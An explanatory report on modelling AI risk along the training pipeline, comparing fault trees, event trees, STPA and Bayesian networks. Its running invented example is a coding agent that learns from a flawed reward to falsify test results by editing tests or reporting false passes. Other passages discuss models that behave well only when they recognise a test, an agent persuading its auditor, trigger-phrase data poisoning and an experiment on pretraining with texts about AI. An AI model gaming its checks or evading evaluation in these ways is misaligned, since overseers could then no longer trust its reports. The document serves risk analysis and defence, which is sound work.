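# Modelling AI risk along the training pipeline: from data, through rewards and preferences, to interacting agents

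## What it means to model risk along the training pipeline

A risk model describes how a source of possible harm could lead to actual harm, and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed the method in the mid-twentieth century, but its use on artificial intelligence is recent. A pipeline risk model covers the whole sequence of steps in making and using an AI system. It starts with the data the developer collected and the rewards that shaped the system's behaviour, and traces their effects through testing and deployment to what the system does in use, alone or alongside other AI systems.

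These systems are mostly agents built on language models. A language model is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numerical connections, that has learned to predict text. An agent is a language model with a memory and tools such as a web browser, run by software that lets it pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

### From raw text to a working agent

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. The stages overlap in practice, and different companies may carry out different stages.

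| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection and curation | Web pages, code, scientific papers; filtering rules; human labelling | A cleaned training corpus |
| Pretraining | The corpus; very large amounts of computing | A base model, which continues any text it receives |
| Post-training | The base model; example answers; judgements of which answer is better; tasks with a score | An assistant or agent model with settled habits |
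| System integration | One or more models; tools, filters, memory, instructions | A usable AI system |
| Deployment and release | The system; users and permissions | Actions in the world; records of use |
| Monitoring and updates | User feedback, performance figures, incident reports | A revised system and, often, new training data |

Most developers publish little about these steps. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published nearly everything about theirs, including the data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so their model is a convenient example. They began with about 9 trillion tokens, or word fragments, of cleaned text, and trained the larger version of the model on about 5.5 trillion. At this stage, the model predicts the next token, and the training process adjusts the network's connections after each error. They then trained the model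 on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code and question-answering, in a shorter phase called midtraining, and after that on long documents.

Post-training has three steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, so it picks up whatever they contain. In preference optimisation, it sees pairs of answers, one better than the other, and training raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a score, called a reward, which training pushes it to raise. The score may come from a person, from a second model that predicts what people would prefer, or from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs the code. Training on this reward favours any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that nobody had in mind when they designed the score.

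Training stages overlap, and the effect of a reward depends on the data the model was trained on earlier. Ettinger and colleagues put instructions and worked reasoning into the midtraining data to prepare the model for post-training, so a behaviour that first appears after post-training may have been learned earlier. They also point to evidence that when midtraining data contain the questions of a later test, rewards unrelated to the right answer can improve the test score as much as correct rewards do.

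System integration changes the object of study from a model to a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A model behind a filter poses very different risks from the same model with access to a company's passwords. Later stages of the pipeline can also feed into earlier ones. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) divides the process into 32 stages and includes a loop from use back to data, through which hostile feedback from users can enter the next round of training. One pipeline can also feed into another. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and the student can pick up the teacher's faults along with its skills.

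### Hazard, harm, scenario and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a tampered dataset, a badly designed reward or a tendency to deceive. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) calls nearly the same thing a "risk source" and defines harm as damage or loss to people, property or the environment. A scenario is the chain of events that leads from one hazard to one harm. In a short example from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), the training data under-represent some groups of people, the resulting system misses skin cancers in those groups, and patients go untreated.

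"Risk" has more than one technical meaning. The general management standard ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which takes in good surprises as well as bad. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, prefer the safety standard ISO/IEC Guide 51, where risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For calculation, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the probability part in two:

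risk = frequency of the initiating event × probability that the whole sequence then runs to harm × severity of the harm

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a company plans to give a new coding agent 10,000 long tasks a year. Based on similar agents, it expects the agent to alter the tests that check its code, instead of fixing the code, in 2% of tasks. Reviewers miss one alteration in ten, and one missed alteration in twenty causes an outage that costs $50,000. The probability that a task leads to an outage is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0001, so the company should expect, on average, one outage and a loss of $50,000 a year. The last two factors are conditional probabilities. For example, 0.1 is the probability that reviewers miss an alteration given that the agent has made one.

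*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as the combination of scenario building and risk estimation. In scenario building, analysts identify the hazard, the conditions it needs, the intermediate events in causal order, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final harm. They can draw the result as a fault tree or a Bayesian network, among other forms. In risk estimation, they then assign a likelihood and a severity. Touzet and colleagues want the two combined because analysts who skip the scenarios estimate whatever happens to be measurable, and scenarios alone cannot help anyone choose between a costly precaution and a cheap one. Most of the AI work they surveyed did only one of the two. They also warn that readers give numbers more weight than the underlying assumptions deserve, which is a particular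 concern in AI because the field has so little data.

### Where current risk models begin

Most quantitative models of AI risk start with a finished AI model and a person who wants to misuse it. The cyberattack models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which follow the method of Murray and colleagues, combine the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that the steps of an attack succeed, and the damage. They account for the AI model through its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A formula by Wisakanto and colleagues, quoted by Touzet and colleagues, starts at the same point. It multiplies the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability of harm if someone does. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026),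 which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, likewise covers only catastrophic misuse and some parts of loss of control, meaning cases in which an AI system acts outside anyone's control.

A capability is something a model can do, while a disposition is a stable tendency to do it. One model may be able to write malicious software but never do so unasked. Another may be mediocre at programming and regularly claim to have finished work it has not done. Touzet and colleagues stress that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and do not measure risk by themselves. This causes little trouble for misuse, because the attacker supplies the intention and the analyst can count attackers. In a loss-of-control scenario, the system's own disposition takes the attacker's place, and a programming benchmark does not measure that disposition. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss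 of Control* (2026) therefore separates misaligned motive from harm-enabling capability, and adds the ability to evade monitoring as a third factor. Its list of motives includes self-preservation and sycophancy, which is the pursuit of approval at the expense of truth.

Dispositions come largely from training, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews several loss-of-control arguments that trace them to it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes one path. A developer wants behaviour X, but the reward measures something slightly different, X′. The tests don't distinguish X from X′, so the developer believes that training worked. In operation, the system meets conditions in which X and X′ differ, and it follows X′. This scenario covers the whole path from reward to hazard,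 but it still has no probabilities.

With probabilities, a pipeline model could help explain the coding agent's 2% rate of altering tests, which a model that begins with the finished system takes as given. Suppose there is a 25% chance that training rewarded passing tests by any means, and that agents trained this way alter tests in 6.8% of tasks, while other agents do so in 0.4%. The average is still 2% (0.25 × 0.068 + 0.75 × 0.004), and the expected loss is still $50,000. But the company can now see that it has a 75% chance of losing about $10,000 a year and a 25% chance of losing about $170,000. It also knows that a sound reward would reduce the expected loss to $10,000, a remedy missing from the original calculation.

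A short search of recent preprints turned up no published risk model that carries numbers through all the stages in this way, though one may still exist. Some work comes close. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) divides a deployed system's risk into shares for datasets, hardware and models, and revises the shares as the system's behaviour is observed. It gives no separate share to rewards or preference training, and leaves interaction among several AI systems as a possible addition. Banerjee and Raju also caution that behaviour alone may not reveal which component is responsible. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) addresses a single link in the pipeline. The forecaster receives a description of a 1,000-example fine-tuning dataset, the training settings and the definition of a failure, and estimates the probability of that failure after training. A framework by Perrier (2025) may be an exception,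 since it models dependent events across a multi-stage process. However, Touzet and colleagues describe the process as "AI-integrated", which may mean that it uses AI rather than produces it.

Law and policy also focus more on the later stages. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to sort governance documents by the stage of the AI lifecycle they cover. Risks came up most often at deployment and at operation and monitoring, rather than at data collection, a pattern the Initiative calls "post-hoc framing". Some risks, including security vulnerabilities and loss of privacy, appeared at all six stages. Risks from several interacting AI systems, at the far end of the pipeline, were among the least covered. The Initiative's summary gives no counts for these findings, though the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) puts the collection at over 1,000 documents.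 According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, most are US government texts in English, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. The documents' coverage also doesn't show where harm originates.

### What an earlier start gains and costs

Modelling risk along the training pipeline gives developers a chance to remove the causes of harmful behaviour. An output filter may block such behaviour in the cases its designers foresaw, but correcting the dataset or reward can change the disposition that produces it.

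Early correction may also be cheaper, although the evidence is indirect. Training and evaluating the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues estimate cost $2.75 million. Pretraining, including midtraining and the long-document phase, took about 47 of those days, and post-training took about nine. A developer who finds a flaw in the corpus before the run can filter the data again, while one who finds it afterwards must repeat weeks of work or try to mask the flaw in post-training. However, these timings come from one project and don't compare the same repair at different stages. Early repair also has a drawback, because strict filtering of very large web collections discards much useful data, as Gipiškis and colleagues note.

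Knowing what a model was rewarded for in training also gives an analyst evidence about its dispositions that the model's behaviour during tests cannot distort. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and performance in tests does not reliably predict risk afterwards. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. If a developer could measure a disposition accurately in the finished model, an analyst might reasonably skip its training history, and Murray and colleagues advise against breaking a step into smaller ones when good data on its outcome already exist.

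However, errors can compound as the number of links grows. If six estimates are each wrong by a factor of two, their product is wrong by a factor of 64 when all the errors point the same way, and typically by a factor of five or six when the errors are independent. Murray and colleagues add that experts who estimate small steps separately may each picture a different mechanism, so the combined figure may not describe a coherent course of events. A longer chain also takes more work to build.

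Modelling risk along the pipeline also requires access that outsiders often lack. They can usually test a released model, but they seldom see its training data, rewards or checkpoints, and they know least about systems that companies use only internally. Developers have some legitimate reasons for this secrecy, such as protecting trade secrets, but it means that independent researchers can study the full pipeline mainly on open models such as Olmo 3. They must then argue that their results carry over to larger, closed models.

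### The questions at each stage

An analyst who accepts these drawbacks works through the questions at each stage of the pipeline in order. Each answer should be a probability or a range, conditional on the earlier answers, with a note of the evidence for it.

1. Data collection and curation: what does the corpus contain, who could have tampered with it, and what did the filters miss?
2. Pretraining: which patterns from the corpus does the base model reproduce? Did midtraining add habits that later stages could strengthen?
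3. Post-training: which behaviour earns the highest score, and how far is it from what the designers wanted? If the two differ, how likely is the model to acquire a lasting disposition, and would that disposition extend beyond the tasks it was trained on?
4. Testing, which developers alternate with post-training: how often does the model show the disposition, and how often would the tests miss it?
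5. System integration: which tools and permissions would let the disposition do damage, and which barriers stand in the way?
6. Deployment: how often will the system meet the conditions that trigger the behaviour? Where many agents interact, do they correct one another's errors or spread them, and could they all fail together because they share the same training?
7. Monitoring and updates: how severe would the harm be by the time someone noticed it, and could records of the faulty behaviour enter the next training corpus?

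## Choosing a structure for the risk model

Before estimating anything, an analyst has to decide how the events in a scenario connect. The analyst can model the same scenario as a tree of causes, a tree of consequences, a set of control loops or a network of variables, and each form requires different evidence. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus at their expert workshop on which form suits which class of AI risk. They add that the choice is hard to revisit later, and that groups who model the same scenario in different forms will have trouble comparing their results.

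A small scenario shows the differences. A developer trains a coding agent by reinforcement learning with a flawed reward, which the agent receives for reporting that all tests passed, whether or not the code works. The agent learns to falsify test results by editing the tests or reporting a pass that never happened. A company gives this agent 10,000 tasks a year. A second AI model, which the developer trained with the same reward, reviews the work. When the reviewer misses a falsified result, faulty code goes into service and may cause an outage.

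The invented figures can stay the same: a 25% chance that the reward is flawed, falsified results in 6.8% of tasks if it is and 0.4% if it isn't, a reviewer that misses 10% of falsified results on average, and a 5% chance that a missed falsification causes a $50,000 outage.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst writes the unwanted event at the top, asks what would have to happen for it to occur, and asks the same of each answer. Connectors called gates join the events. An AND gate requires everything beneath it, while an OR gate requires at least one thing beneath it. For a single task, the tree looks like this:

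- An outage occurs (AND)
  - The agent falsifies the test result (OR)
    - A habit learned from the reward causes it (AND)
      - The reward was flawed: 0.25
      - The habit shows itself in this task: 0.064
    - Something else causes it: 0.004
  - The reviewer misses it: 0.1
  - The hidden fault brings the service down: 0.05

For two events A and B, the gates follow two rules:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

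P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If the events are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B). The subtraction in the OR rule avoids double-counting tasks in which both events happen. The learned habit contributes 0.25 × 0.064 = 0.016, and the OR gate gives 0.016 + 0.004 − 0.000064, or about 0.02. Multiplying this by 0.1 and 0.05 gives 0.0001, or one outage a year, as before.

A fault tree shows which combinations of failures are sufficient for the harm. Engineers call the smallest such combinations minimal cut sets. This tree has two. One includes the flawed reward, the other includes other causes, and both include the reviewer's miss, so a better reviewer helps in either case. The tree does not show timing or partial failures. It also places the reward and the reviewer on separate branches, and the calculation above treated them as independent, even though the same reward shaped the reviewer.

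An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and splits at each point where something may hold or fail. Here the initiating event is a falsified result, which the agent produces about 200 times a year. The reviewer catches 180 and misses 20. Of those 20, one causes an outage and 19 leave faulty code in service that does no damage for now. The tree shows the intermediate outcomes, which matter because a company that sees 180 catches a year has plenty of warning. However, it takes the 200 as given. An analyst could instead start the tree at the flawed reward and ask whether the developer notices the flaw before training, whether training instils the habit and whether testing reveals it. But every yes-or-no split can double the number of paths, so six splits can give up to 64.

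The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees. Such work grew into the wider practice of probabilistic risk assessment, which assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail before it does.

### Adapting the trees to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption fits AI badly. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known or modelled failure rates, the way a power grid divides into generators, lines and breakers. A model may also satisfy its objective in a way its designers never considered. For example, an analyst who had never seen an agent edit its own tests might have left that branch off the tree.

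Their method therefore has assessors look for hazards in four categories of system "aspects": capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system has the access and means to do) and impact domains (the parts of the world it can affect). For the coding agent, these might be its skill at programming, its knowledge of how test software reports a pass, its permission to write to the test folder, and the services that run on its code. In each category, assessors ask what could go wrong either because the system is competent or because it isn't. For example, the coding agent can disguise a falsified test if it programs well, but it has more failing tests to hide if it programs badly.

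Assessors then trace pathways in both directions. They start from an aspect such as the write permission and follow its possible consequences, then start from an outage and ask which features of the system could have enabled it. They place likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude, because there is no failure record from which to calculate exact probabilities. They document the evidence and assumptions behind each placement and record the results in a risk report card. Murray and colleagues report that the method suggests estimating likelihood with the three-factor formula quoted earlier, which multiplies the probabilities of capability, misuse and harm.

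Bands show how uncertain each factor is, but multiplying them compounds the uncertainty. If each of three factors spans a tenfold range, their product spans a thousandfold range. Murray and colleagues also object that searching through aspects could produce an overwhelming choice of scenarios.

The method starts with a finished system. The coding agent can write a false report, so the first factor is close to 1, and nobody is misusing the agent, so the middle factor has no obvious meaning. A pipeline version would add training history as a fifth category of aspects. It would also replace the middle factor with a chain of three probabilities: that the reward is flawed, that the agent is disposed to falsify given that reward, and that it acts on the disposition. Routes that don't pass through the reward would need their own chains.

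Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an AI risk organisation, developed a six-step method by working on cyberattacks. The method first narrows down the scenarios, then puts numbers on those that remain.

1. Analysts choose scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack. Their lists allowed 560 combinations, which they cut down by historical frequency, plausibility and the ways in which AI could help.
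2. They break each scenario into the quantities named earlier: attackers, attempts, chances of success and damage.
3. They estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI, from past frequencies and incident reports. An expert checks the result. In one trial, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave a reviewer, and he objected to all three. That is reassuring, but it's one man and three numbers.
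4. They choose indicators of what an AI model can do. These are mostly benchmarks that researchers trust, that the best models haven't yet mastered, and whose tasks resemble the step in question.
5. Experts estimate how each quantity would change if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the model could reliably solve. They do this for about five levels of difficulty, giving a best guess and a range each time, then discuss their answers and revise them.
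6. A computer draws random values from all the ranges many times over, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, and the results form a distribution of annual damage.

The method produces a claim that a decision-maker can use, such as the probability that damage exceeds a certain sum. But it starts from a finished model, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the third step works differently for loss of control, a risk that does not exist without AI. For the coding agent, an analyst could replace attacks with tasks and use an agent trained with a sound reward as the baseline. The rise from 0.4% to 6.8% would then measure the effect of the flaw in the reward. The indicators would have to come from training, for instance the share of high-scoring attempts in which the agent had edited a test.

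### STPA: safety as a problem of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen while every part works as designed. Trees, by contrast, suit systems in which parts break. STPA has four stages, and the last produces the loss scenarios.

The analyst begins by naming the losses that the people concerned refuse to accept, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough, which is narrower than a source of harm. For the coding company, the loss is an outage and the hazard is "faulty code is in service with a false test report". The analyst then inverts the hazard to get a safety constraint, which is that no code may enter service on the basis of a false test report.

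The next stage is to map who controls what. Each controller sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The reviewer controls which code goes into service by approving or rejecting it, and receives the test report as feedback. Earlier in the pipeline, the developer controls the agent's training by setting the reward, and receives the agent's scores as feedback.

The analyst then takes every control action and asks about four ways in which it could become unsafe.

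| How the action becomes unsafe | The reviewer rejects code | The developer corrects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't happen | Falsified work passes | Training continues to pay for false reports |
| It happens and causes a hazard | Honest reports of failing tests meet so many rejections that staff bypass the review | The new reward penalises one trick, and the agent learns another that is harder to see |
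| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The rejection arrives after the code is in service | The correction arrives after the habit has formed |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The block ends before anyone has fixed the code | Training with the new reward stops before the habit has gone |

In the last stage, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could happen. Many explanations involve the controller's "process model", its beliefs about the thing it controls. In this example, the reviewer takes a passing report as evidence that the code works, but the agent writes the report. The agent raises its reward and the reviewer checks what it receives, as each was trained to do, and the faulty code still goes into service.

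STPA shows such loops and the people and organisations in them, but it doesn't estimate how likely a loss scenario is or identify which of many scenarios to spend the budget on.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to an AI company that uses an agent of unknown trustworthiness for its own research. Mylius started from a published sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, then listed six losses and 18 hazards and traced one loss, the leak of secret code, to its causes. Some causes were technical, such as a memory reset that nobody verified. Others were human or organisational. Security staff might lack the authority to enforce a shutdown when research managers wanted to carry on, and the agent might persuade the person auditing its work.

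The analysis identified causes that the sketch had left implicit. This is weak evidence for STPA in particular, because the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might produce similar results. On the effort required, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects in the design of online services. Catching these defects at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of those services, not AI. Mylius also accepts that the method is qualitative, and argues that expert judgement may be the best available where data are sparse and the possible harm is severe.

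*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* gives analysts a table of prompts for systems in which people control a process that contains AI. The prompts most useful for a pipeline model concern false beliefs about training. One covers the mismatch described earlier between X (here, working code) and X′ (a passing report). Another covers the case where the reward is right but the trained model pursues something else, Y, which happens to look like X throughout testing. The coding agent might have learned to satisfy whoever reads its report, which leads to the same behaviour as long as the readers check the code. A third covers the case where the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until detection is unlikely.

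These beliefs all lead the developer to think, mistakenly, that training worked, but they call for different remedies. A better reward removes X′ but may leave Y unchanged. More tests of the usual kind could expose Y if they cover new situations, but would do little about a model that recognises tests. Further prompts cover developers who under- or overestimate the model's capabilities, and those who don't notice that conditions in use have drifted from the training data.

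Both papers analyse a system in operation. Mylius leaves out the work done before deployment, and training appears in the table of prompts only as something the controller may be wrong about. To cover training, an analyst would add the training loop to the map, as in the right-hand column above, with the developer as controller, data selection and rewards as control actions, and evaluations as feedback. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* lists the other lifecycle phases as future work and also leaves out multi-agent systems.

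### Bayesian networks

In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws a variable for each uncertain matter and an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences. Six yes-or-no variables cover the coding scenario:

- R: the reward is flawed
- D: the agent has a disposition to falsify results
- T: the agent passes the developer's tests before release
- F: the agent falsifies the result of a given task
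- M: the reviewer would miss a falsified result
- H: an outage follows

Arrows run from R to D, from D to both T and F, from R to M, and from F and M to H. The probability of any complete combination is then a product, with one term for each variable given its direct causes (the bar stands for "given"):

P(R, D, T, F, M, H) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(T | D) × P(F | D) × P(M | R) × P(H | F, M)

This factorisation reduces the number of probabilities to estimate from 63 to 13. A full table for six yes-or-no variables has 64 entries, the last of which is fixed by the rest. The reduction comes from the missing arrows, each of which is an assumption. For example, omitting an arrow from R to T means assuming that the reward affects the test results only through the agent's disposition.

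A network can also be used to reason backwards, from outcomes to causes. Of the 2% of tasks with a falsified result, 1.7 percentage points come from the case in which the reward is flawed (0.25 × 0.068). One falsified result therefore raises the probability of a flawed reward from 25% to 85%. A clean result in the developer's tests would lower the probability of a flawed reward, by an amount that depends on how often an agent with the disposition passes those tests.

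Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose such networks for deciding when the cyber risk from an AI model becomes intolerable. Most of the company frameworks they reviewed define thresholds by capability and in words, such as "meaningful uplift" to an unskilled attacker. The AI company Magic's policy is unusual in giving figures, including a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new security flaws. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds that an assessor can calculate and update. Their case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up passwords or money. They consider how AI changes the realism of the messages, the choice of victims, and the automation and volume of attacks. They turn these factors, along with the countermeasures, into variables that evidence could inform. Some of that evidence comes from benchmarks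 and from red-teaming exercises, in which experts try to make a system misbehave.

The network includes the defences, so the result reflects the balance between attack and protection. If the calculated risk exceeds the threshold, the developer might have to pause deployment or submit to an audit. The weakness of this approach is that it needs many probabilities, and experts in this field have little history to calibrate them against. A yes-or-no variable with five yes-or-no causes needs 32 probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

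This network, too, begins with a finished AI model. Extending it to cover training would take fewer changes than extending the other methods, because any variable without a cause can be given one by adding an arrow. The model's capabilities could become effects of its training data, and a new variable for its disposition could become an effect of its reward. Each new arrow would require probabilities that can come only from experiments on training.

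### Dependence between estimates

A risk model with n parameters has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parameters, so five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45. The parameters in any pair may be related. According to the workshop paper by Jackson and colleagues, most current risk models assume that the parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection.

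Murray and colleagues limit the problem by avoiding steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. This removes dependencies that are visible in the sequence of events, but not those that come from a shared cause in training, such as a reward that can affect several steps at once.

The coding company's reviewer is a case of this. Suppose that it misses 25% of falsified results if the reward was flawed and 5% if the reward was sound. Averaged over the two possibilities, the miss rate is still 10% (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05). An analyst who assumes independence multiplies 0.02 by 0.1 and expects 20 missed falsifications a year. The correct calculation keeps the two cases apart:

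0.25 × 0.068 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.004 × 0.05 = 0.0044

That is 44 a year, and the expected loss is $110,000 rather than $50,000. The reviewer performs worst when the agent falsifies most.

A shared cause also lets the model represent dependence with few probabilities. If one yes-or-no variable affects ten others that have no further connection, the network needs 21 probabilities: one for the cause and two for each of the ten. Treating the ten as fully independent would need ten, and a table of them with no assumptions would need 1,023. The smaller network is valid only if the named cause accounts for the whole relationship among the ten. Where nobody can name a cause, analysts can use a copula, one of the techniques that Touzet and colleagues review, which joins separate probability distributions with a stated strength of association. Someone still has to estimate that strength, and the workshop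 paper warns that such extra parameters can be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of adding them. It counts this as an argument for small models.

### Feedback between generations

A Bayesian network cannot contain directed loops. If D depended on F and F on D, the factorisation would have no variable to begin with. The pipeline, however, does contain such loops. The company may store the coding agent's finished tasks, and the developer may train the next agent on them. Falsified results that nobody caught then become examples for that agent to imitate. A real loop of this kind contributed to OpenAI's models repeatedly mentioning goblins in their answers.

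Copying the network for each generation of the AI model removes the loop. The agent's disposition in generation 1 influences the corpus for generation 2, which influences the disposition in generation 2, and so on. All the arrows then point forwards in time.

Suppose that a new generation has a 25% chance of acquiring the habit if its predecessor lacked it, and 40% if its predecessor had it. If the first generation's chance is 25%, the second's is 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25, or about 28.8%, the third's is 29.3%, and later ones settle near 29.4%. With these invented figures, the probability rises somewhat because of the loop and then levels off. A single network for one generation could not distinguish this pattern from steady growth. To represent a habit that also gets stronger each time, the analyst would need to replace the yes-or-no variable with one that has several degrees of the disposition,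 which requires larger tables.

Each copy of the network adds probabilities to estimate. With a variable added for falsified work in the corpus, the coding network needs 16 for the first generation and 17 for each later one, or 50 for three generations. The analyst can reduce this to 18 by reusing the same tables throughout. This assumes that each generation responds to its data and rewards as the last one did, which is a strong assumption because developers change their filters, training methods and model sizes between generations. Errors in early generations also carry over into later ones.

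Workshop participants discussed the same trade-off for attackers and defenders who adapt to each other. Variables indexed by time are technically feasible, but they add many parameters and much uncertainty. One alternative is to keep a static model and replace it often, though participants doubted that the field has the resources to keep up. Another is agent-based modelling, in which a computer simulates many actors and their interactions step by step. STPA handles loops easily because it consists of them, but analysts can't use it to determine whether a loop grows or dies away.

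### Choosing by the decision

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, pairs traditional techniques with risks that follow a straight causal path, and methods such as STPA with risks that arise from feedback and interaction. This is a reasonable start, but a training pipeline contains both kinds of risk. In the coding scenario, the causal path runs straight from the reward to the outage, then back into the pipeline through the next corpus.

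The analyst should instead base the choice on the decision at hand, using the simplest structure in which the available options can lead to different results. Suppose the company could replace its reviewer with one that misses 10% of falsified results, whatever happened to the reward. In a fault tree that assumes independence, the swap doesn't change the expected loss, because the average miss rate is the same. In the network, it cuts the expected loss from $110,000 to $50,000. Repairing the reward would cut it to $5,000. The company can't compare these options in a structure that leaves out the link between the reward and the reviewer.

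| Decision | Structure to use |
|---|---|
| Which of many possible hazards to examine first | Probabilistic risk assessment with broad bands |
| Who needs the authority to stop or correct the system, and what they need to know | STPA |
| Which barrier to add against a particular harm | Fault tree, if the causes are independent |
| How to prepare for the aftermath of a known failure | Event tree |
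| Whether the expected damage from a well-documented kind of attack justifies a safeguard | SaferAI's six steps |
| Whether to change the data, the reward or a later check | Bayesian network with variables for training |
| Whether to train the next model on this one's output | Bayesian network repeated for each generation |

The decision also determines how good the estimates must be. Rough estimates can be enough to rank two precautions, since the ranking may stay the same despite large errors in both. Setting a release threshold calls for cautious, upper-end estimates, and the workshop paper notes that a model suited to one of these uses may not suit the other. The workshop's participants expected the field to need several models.

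For a developer deciding what to fix along the whole pipeline, it makes sense to start with STPA, which requires no probabilities and shows the feedback loops and the people who can intervene. The analyst can then build a small Bayesian network around the causes the developer can change, and repeat it for a second generation of the AI model only if the first generation's output will be used to train the second.

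## Assessing hazards in the training data

The analyst first estimates the probabilities that concern the training data. For each source of text, these are how likely the finished model is to have a particular unwanted disposition if the developer trains on that source, and how likely if the developer leaves it out. Estimating the two probabilities takes five steps.

1. List the data sources of every stage, including material that is easy to overlook, such as another model's outputs or records of earlier agents' work. Note who wrote each source, who could have altered it and how large it is.
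2. Name the disposition that each source might instil.
3. Screen the sources with keyword lists, classifiers or human readers, and estimate how much the screening misses. The sample for this estimate has to be separate from the one used to build the filter.
4. Run a controlled training comparison on the sources that remain in doubt. The developer trains two models that differ only in that source, gives both the same post-training, and tests them.
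5. Record the effect as a conditional probability, along with the size of the model, the stage at which the data entered, the post-training and the test.

For the coding agent in the previous section, the list might begin like this:

| Stage | Source | Disposition it might instil | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web texts about AI systems | Behaving as the AI systems in those texts behave | Train with and without them |
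| Pretraining | Pages that strangers can edit | A hidden behaviour that a certain phrase sets off | Trace where documents came from |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Code written by contractors | Carelessness that spreads beyond code | Test on unrelated requests |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Outputs of a teacher model | Any fault the teacher has | Test the teacher |
| Preference optimisation | Pairs of test reports, one marked as better | Favouring confident reports over accurate ones | Have a second person mark a sample |
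| Updates | Finished tasks of earlier agents | Falsifying test results | Rerun the tests on a sample |

In the fifth step, it is easy to confuse how often one particular model misbehaves with how often training produces a model that misbehaves. Suppose the developer trains 20 small agents, ten with the old task records and ten without, and four of the first ten and one of the second ten learn to falsify results. The estimates are 40% and 10%, but with so few runs the 95% confidence intervals are 12% to 74% and 0.3% to 45%. An experiment with a single run per condition, which is often all that anyone can afford in pretraining, measures only how often those particular models misbehave.

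### Texts about AI in the pretraining data

Web text includes a great deal of writing about AI, from films with murderous computers to technical papers on deceptive models. A model might learn from it how an AI assistant is expected to act. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They varied only the material about AI, in four main conditions:

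- Unfiltered: the web text as it came.
- Filtered: a keyword list removed documents about AI, and documents that showed other intelligent non-human beings in a bad light. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data. Repeated documents from the remainder filled the gap.
- Misalignment texts added: the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents in which AI systems choose a harmful action, at about 1% of all tokens.
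- Alignment texts added: the same, except that the AI systems choose the acceptable action, often after considering the harmful one.

Language models wrote the nearly 15 million synthetic documents, which included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and plot summaries.

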